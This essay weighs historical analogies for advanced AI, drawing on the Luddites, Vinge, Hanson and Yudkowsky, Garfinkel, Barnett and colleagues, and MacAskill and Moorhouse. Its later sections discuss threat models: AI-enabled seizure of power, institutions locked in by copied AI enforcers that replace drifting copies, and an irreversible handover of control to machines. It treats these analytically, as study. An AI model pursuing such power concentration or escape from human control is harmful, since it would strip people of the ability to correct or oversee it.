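People who want to reassure others select cases too. The podcast Pessimists Archive catalogues the fears people had about inventions such as the telephone when they were new, and Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) objects to treating such a collection as an argument. A collection of unjustified fears cannot show that fears are usually unjustified. In the 1920s several doctors correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison the public, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

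*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) is more careful in what it concludes from past warnings about new technology. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics feared that printing and the internet would damage the mind. The essay treats these false alarms as a reason to start with less confidence in the next warning. It adds that the next warning could still be correct, because earlier tools mostly left the reasoning to people and AI agents may not.

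### Who paid for the long-run gain

In the 1810s the Luddites, mostly skilled textile workers in the Midlands and north of England, smashed machines that threatened their trades. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Transformer observes that groups of workers have very rarely blocked a technology for good, and predicts that resistance to AI will fail too.

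That is a reasonable inference about who wins, but it does not show that the losers were mistaken. For about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits in Britain rose while wages and living standards did not, which economic historians call Engels' Pause. A man who was 25 when the soldiers arrived was over 50 when it ended. He was right about his own life, even though his great-grandchildren were far better off.

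British wages also leave out many of the people industrialisation harmed. The new mills needed cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew most of it. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

*Power and Progress*, by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, covers a thousand years of such cases. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) identifies their main target as the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that machines which raise productivity will also raise wages and benefit everyone. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to aim for AI that makes workers more useful.

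The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that the history of technology supports neither the optimists nor those who expect AI to change little. The Industrial Revolution harmed many people for decades, which offers little reassurance to those living through a similar change. It also altered almost everything, so it hardly suggests that new machines leave society much as it was.

Some writers use history to argue against regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recalls past alarms about inventions such as the printing press to argue that lawmakers should show restraint. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) concludes that every earlier technology developed by evolution, that AI is doing the same, and that strict rules are therefore unwarranted. But "evolution" describes the pace of a change, and a slow change can still be large. Farming spread so gradually that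 few people probably noticed, yet it changed how nearly everyone lived.

Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether advanced AI would transform society come mostly from different views of how technology changes history, and much less from disagreement about the technology itself. Their claim explains why the same evidence doesn't change either side's mind, but it probably goes too far. Whether AI can do a particular job without supervision is a question about the technology, and the answer would change many people's forecasts.

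### Tools, rabbits and horses

Another complaint is that comparisons with past inventions understate AI's significance. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence with the rise of human life on Earth. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

His comparison has a mechanism behind it. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, in which unsuccessful variants die out. People can imagine the result of an action and reject it without trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that did this much faster than we do would have a similar advantage over us.

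Vinge's argument rests on more than a resemblance, though intelligence gives only a small advantage where thinking can't replace trying, as in a long drug trial. His argument concerns machines more intelligent than people, so it doesn't necessarily apply to every product sold as AI. He said he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast period still has a few years left.

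People who call AI a normal technology compare it with electricity, but no earlier tool could plan a task and carry it out as AI agents can. People have long depended on things that act by themselves, such as sheepdogs, employees and governments, and any of these might be a better guide to AI agents than a machine.

In a paper presented at a Hoover Institution seminar, the historian Matthew Lowenstein compares people facing superintelligent AI to horses. He doubts that comparative advantage would protect people, as is often claimed. Under that principle, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the weaker can specialise in whatever it does least badly. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the land and feed they needed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the 1910s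 to about 3 million in 1960.

But horses owned no land and had no vote. The comparison is frightening mainly for people who would depend entirely on selling their labour, and more frightening if people also lose their political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### The alternative is theory

Hanson thought that reasoning only from how AI works was worse than using historical analogies. Economists have spent decades testing their ideas about growth on many different cases, whereas Yudkowsky's theory was largely his own and hadn't been tested this way, so it could be wrong without anyone noticing.

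Hanson's cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If rapid self-improvement were easy to start, this group should have advanced much faster than everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison absurd, because Engelbart's tools only slightly improved the minds designing them.

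Yudkowsky thought theory was enough for a moon rocket, whose parts all behave predictably, but for ordinary projects he preferred the record of similar ones, because planners are too hopeful. For something wholly new, he accepted only loose conclusions without figures, such as that progress should speed up. He could not easily think of a past case in which this kind of reasoning had competed with simple extrapolation. Hanson gave a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

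Even Vinge, who expected a complete break with the past, drew on it when he tried to describe what would come next: "I have only analogies to point to."

Measurements can now replace some of this guesswork. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before bears directly on the loop that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over. But nobody can measure how a society will absorb a change that hasn't happened yet, so researchers can only study how past societies absorbed earlier changes.

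### What a comparison has to state

RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* sets a good basic standard by examining how AI differs from nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, as well as how it resembles them. Predicting a new era requires more than that. The table gives the details needed for one of the better comparisons, between AI workers and the growing populations of the past.

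| What to state | Population growth and AI workers |
|---|---|
| The shared property | Extra output leads to extra workers |
| How it worked before | More people had more ideas, which raised output again |
| What else it needed | People free to try out new ideas, and a way to pass them on |
| Important differences | AI workers have owners, and they don't buy what they produce |
| Cases that fit badly | In 1800 China had about thirty times Britain's population, but industry began in Britain |
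| Who gains, and when | Owners of machines first, and workers perhaps much later or never |
| What would count against it | AI does most research and most jobs for a decade, and growth stays the same |

People most often get the second row wrong, because the property that interests them usually arrives along with other changes, as literacy usually does with schooling. Scribner and Cole could separate literacy from schooling among the Vai, and China offers a similar check here. If a large population were enough to start industry, it should have started in China. Anyone making the comparison with AI workers therefore also has to explain what Britain had that China lacked, and whether an economy run by machines would have it.

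## What people at the start of an era can foresee and shape

Many people who expect AI to begin a new era draw a practical conclusion. They think that people alive now have an unusual chance to influence the future, and that some of them should change careers to take it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, examined this step in a talk to effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. He set out the reasoning roughly like this:

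1. What matters most about our actions is how they affect future generations.
2. Technology will probably make the distant future very different from the present.
3. AI will probably cause more of that difference than other technologies.
4. So working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

Garfinkel found the first three claims largely convincing but denied that the fourth follows from them. A technology can change almost everything without giving anyone at the start a way to steer it. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today, and doubted that the man could have done much to help.

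The Englishman lacked leverage. To have leverage in Garfinkel's sense, a person must find something that could go either way and whose result will last, and must be able to tell beforehand whether that result will be good or bad.

### A farmer, a scribe and an Englishman

The same conditions can be applied to people at the start of earlier eras.

| Decision | Could it have gone another way? | Has the result lasted? | Could anyone have foreseen the effect? |
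|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer sows wild wheat, about 9500 BCE | Hardly, since farming began separately in several regions | Yes, wheat supplies about a fifth of the world's calories | No |
| A scribe in Uruk counts in sixties, about 3200 BCE | Yes, accountants in what is now Iran counted animals in tens | Yes, in minutes and degrees | No |
| An engineer improves a steam engine, 1780 | Probably only by some years | Yes | No |
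| Delegates in Philadelphia give every state equal votes in the US Senate, 1787 | Yes, five states voted for it and four against | Yes | Partly |

Early farmers were in the weakest position to foresee or shape the era they were starting. Domesticated plants took roughly a hundred generations to become dominant in the Near East, so no single generation would have noticed much change. A farmer who gave up farming would not have stopped the neighbours from continuing. To judge whether farming was a good idea, early farmers would also have had to foresee measles, taxation and cities, all thousands of years away.

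A scribe in Uruk helped to invent writing, but he had less influence over important things than over how we divide the hour. His way of counting reached us through Babylonian and then Greek astronomers, but few people are better or worse off for having sixty minutes in an hour. If he had refused to keep accounts of the labourers' rations, his superiors could have trained somebody else. Later scribes copied one list of officials' titles almost unchanged for more than a thousand years, but that did not keep many of the posts from disappearing.

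The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia made a decision that still shapes American politics. They gave every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about thirteen times as many people as the smallest, and today the largest has nearly seventy times as many. The delegates could not have foreseen California, but they knew the rule would favour small states, which is why the small states insisted on it.

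Englishmen had a similar opportunity in 1787, when a group in London began a campaign against the slave trade. Parliament abolished the British trade twenty years later. Historians disagree about whether others would soon have succeeded if this group had failed. Still, Garfinkel's Englishman might have done better to think about laws and morals than about steam engines. Neither case shows that the start of an era offers more such opportunities than other times, since people also write constitutions and campaign for reforms in centuries when technology hardly changes.

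### Kings and cities on two continents

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had much in common when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, despite more than 10,000 years of separate history. Both had kings, hereditary nobles, tax officials, irrigated fields, money and large stone buildings. If early decisions mattered a great deal, societies separated for so long should have ended up very different. The paper concludes that societies facing similar problems have little choice about how to solve them.

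They found the same pattern among individual inventors. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They argue that if one company refuses to build AI that can replace workers, another will build it, so humanity can delay such AI but not avoid it.

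Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. This gives them an interest in the conclusion, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay includes zero among the similarities, but Spain learned it from Arabic writers, who had it from India. It also credits both sides with standing professional armies, yet most Aztec soldiers were commoners who farmed between campaigns. Hall and Héroult worked from the same published chemistry, so they were hardly isolated. Some inventions also arrive long after they become possible. People first flew in a hot-air balloon in 1783, using cloth, paper and a fire, all of which had been available for centuries.

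Nobody in Uruk could have prevented kings and cities from ever existing, because people in the Americas developed them independently. The Inca also built some 40,000 kilometres of roads, and Cortés reported that more than 60,000 people a day came to one Aztec market. But the Inca had little use for markets or money, and the Aztecs had no carts. Societies converged on broad institutions such as the state, but life in those states differed in many ways.

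Mesoamerica's first undisputed cities appeared about three thousand years after Uruk. When the Spanish arrived, they brought steel, horses and smallpox, and within a century central Mexico had lost most of its people. A delay can therefore matter enormously to the people who live through it, even if it doesn't change which technologies eventually exist.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent cases of human choice, saying that the United States could nearly give up building nuclear power stations because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them. But only nine countries have them today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. Nobody has used one in war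 since 1945. Governments failed to prevent the technology but still influenced who had it and what they did with it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, replied that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together, and so could choose which technologies to pursue. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, wants developers to build the AI equivalent of renewable energy, a better alternative to the technology he opposes. Solar power is a fair precedent, because governments subsidised it for years before it could compete on price. But it also shows that such alternatives can take decades to develop, since the first practical solar cell dates from 1954. Drago founded an AI company, so he too has a commercial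 interest in the answer.

### Regimes that could be copied

AI might give people more lasting influence than any earlier technology if it let them lock institutions or values in place. Karnofsky relied on this possibility when he argued that ours could be the most important century. In a Cold Takes post on the weak points of his case, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment drew partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who then developed the idea with two colleagues in the longer paper *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022).

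"AGI and Lock-In" argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

A digital record could preserve someone's values unchanged even after that person changes their mind, or dies and is succeeded by people who want other things. The record could be a written code, a complete AI system, or an emulation of a founder's brain. Later officials could consult the AI system or the emulation about cases that nobody had foreseen.

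The institution could run on identical AI enforcers, like the loyal copies that Shulman proposed in 2010. If one of them began to drift, the others could detect and replace it.

Storage devices fail, but an institution can correct the errors by keeping several copies in different places, comparing them regularly and restoring whatever most of them agree on. Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy has a one in a thousand chance each year of getting any given bit wrong, and that the errors are independent.

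| Copies | Chance per year that most copies have a given digit wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| 11 | About 1 in 2,000 trillion |

With eleven copies, a text as long as the US Constitution would acquire one wrong digit about every six billion years. An AI system contains far more digits, but ten more copies would easily make up for that.

The second and third parts are meant to protect the first, and American law shows why a text alone is not enough. In 1896 the Supreme Court decided that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation on trains. In 1954 different judges decided that the same words forbade segregation in state schools. If the country could have saved the judges of 1896 and consulted fresh copies of them for ever, the later decision might never have come.

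No past ruler could save and copy his officials. The kings of Uruk had to rely on sons, generals and scribes, who all had their own ideas. Garfinkel observed that, apart from the major religions, history offers very few examples of lock-in lasting even hundreds of years. That is a good reason to doubt predictions about ordinary institutions, but it is weak evidence against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's mechanism, which depends on such copying.

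Another reason for doubt is that error correction cannot remove a mistake that most of the copies share. Developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems exactly the values they intend. If they misjudge what a system values, every copy will have the same fault, and the institution will preserve it.

The enforcers would also have to learn. A judge saved in 1896 would need to find out what a mobile phone is before ruling on a search of one, and what he learned might change his views. Resetting him after each case would keep him loyal but erase what he had learned, an objection Hanson had raised to Shulman's earlier proposal. An institution that could never learn might also lose to a rival that could. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore assume that the institution has enough power to fend off challengers, through agreement among the leading states or dominance over them. They claim that such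 an institution would be possible, but say much less about whether anyone would choose it or manage to set it up.

Even if they are right, a government or company that set up such an institution would have extraordinary influence, while most people alive at the time might have none. That influence would also be hard to use well. Garfinkel doubts that anyone can judge which features of the world will still be good after everything around them has changed. In 1780, for example, many respectable people would have preserved slavery.

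In 2018 he thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon. He found it plausible that people would eventually hand so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back, but if that took a thousand years, he saw little anyone could do about it in advance. Some forecasters now expect AI to be able to automate all office work within a few years, a far shorter timescale. But people might still be able to switch off an AI system that can do their jobs, so these forecasts do not establish when the handover would become irreversible.

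### Whether anyone can describe the next era

People who cannot foresee anything about the next era have no reason to prefer one way of shaping it to another. Vinge came close to this position in his 1993 essay. He thought greater-than-human intelligence was inevitable if it was possible, because any country that banned it would only ensure somebody else got it first. But he also wrote that humans, as "the initiators", could set the starting conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters a great deal but it may be unclear which push is right.

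He described the arrival of such intelligence as a point at which "our models must be discarded". LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012) supports this view by arguing that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence's actions would have to be superintelligent too. That may be true of its individual decisions, but a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could foresee some results in the same way, but this would be much harder for someone who did not know them.

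Hanson takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks social scientists can assume that one new technology works and apply the standard findings of economics and other fields to work out what society would be like. He used this method to describe a society of uploads in great detail, though he called many of his conclusions weak guesses.

In September 1998 Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's idea of the singularity. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, after which Vinge replied and anyone could join in. Hanson and Vinge disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found little to object to in his revised phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

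Hanson and Vinge still disagreed about whether this change would be special. Hanson had argued that July that prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks, but that there is no date at which it becomes impossible. Vinge replied in September to people who preferred to call the change a "horizon". He said the word suggested earlier technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. He thought this one would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

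Thomas Malthus's error shows a risk in Hanson's method. Malthus's theory that population growth keeps most people near subsistence fitted the several thousand years before he published it in 1798, but it soon stopped being true in his own country. Over the next century the population of England and Wales more than tripled, and wages still ended up much higher. Malthus was wrong because a condition he had taken for granted was changing. A theory can hold in a new era only if the conditions it depends on also hold, and people at the start may not know which conditions those are.

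Hanson's forecast already has a version of this problem, since AI will probably replace human workers before uploads can. His economic analysis applies to AI better than his description of daily life does, because AI systems need not have the friendships, ambitions and family loyalties that he expected uploads to keep.

Shaping an era takes less foresight than predicting what a whole society will look like. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia knew nothing of railways or computers, but they foresaw who would benefit from the rule they adopted. The effects of a rule about who holds power may be easier to predict than those of a machine, because people who gain power from a rule have a reason to defend it.

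### What could be ready in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus on rules and institutions of this kind. They expect AI to do more and more research until it produces a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so they would have to manage the century as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

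MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main problems. They also think that some preparation is pointless. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, extra human work on finding them will matter only until then. But they give several reasons why making sure that AI is safe and then leaving every other problem to it would fail.

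Some problems will arise before AI can help solve them. For example, a politician or company could use AI to seize power before anyone has a system wise enough to advise on preventing it, and would then own the most capable systems.

Other solutions take time. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and officials stay in post for years. The main treaty on outer space has been in force since 1967, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make important new agreements by about 2027. These agreements could determine who may claim resources beyond the Earth, long before anyone can use them.

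Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The weaker country, with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the proceeds, and the stronger one might likewise prefer a guaranteed four-fifths. They would have to agree before either wins, because the winner would have nothing to gain from sharing. The winner might break its promise for the same reason, so the deal helps only if the loser can enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope that AI could help.

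AI researchers will also lose most of their influence over companies once AI does the research. For now, they can refuse to work for companies that behave badly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union to do this together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for urgency depends on the speed of change they predict. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations will determine the pace, governments will have more time to learn by trial and error, and some early rules will turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed. Bad rules can last as long as good ones, and critics of the Senate would cite it as an example. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation is cheap, and they favour measures that would help in many different futures, such as training civil servants to use AI.

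They also suggest that governments agree in advance on what would count as the start of the acceleration, since people may not notice a change that comes in small steps. Their example is the moment when AI has taken over half the work of machine-learning researchers. METR's estimate for Anthropic does not show whether this has happened, because it measures the pace of progress, not the share of the work AI does. A government using such a threshold would first have to decide how to measure it, and would need companies to let someone check.
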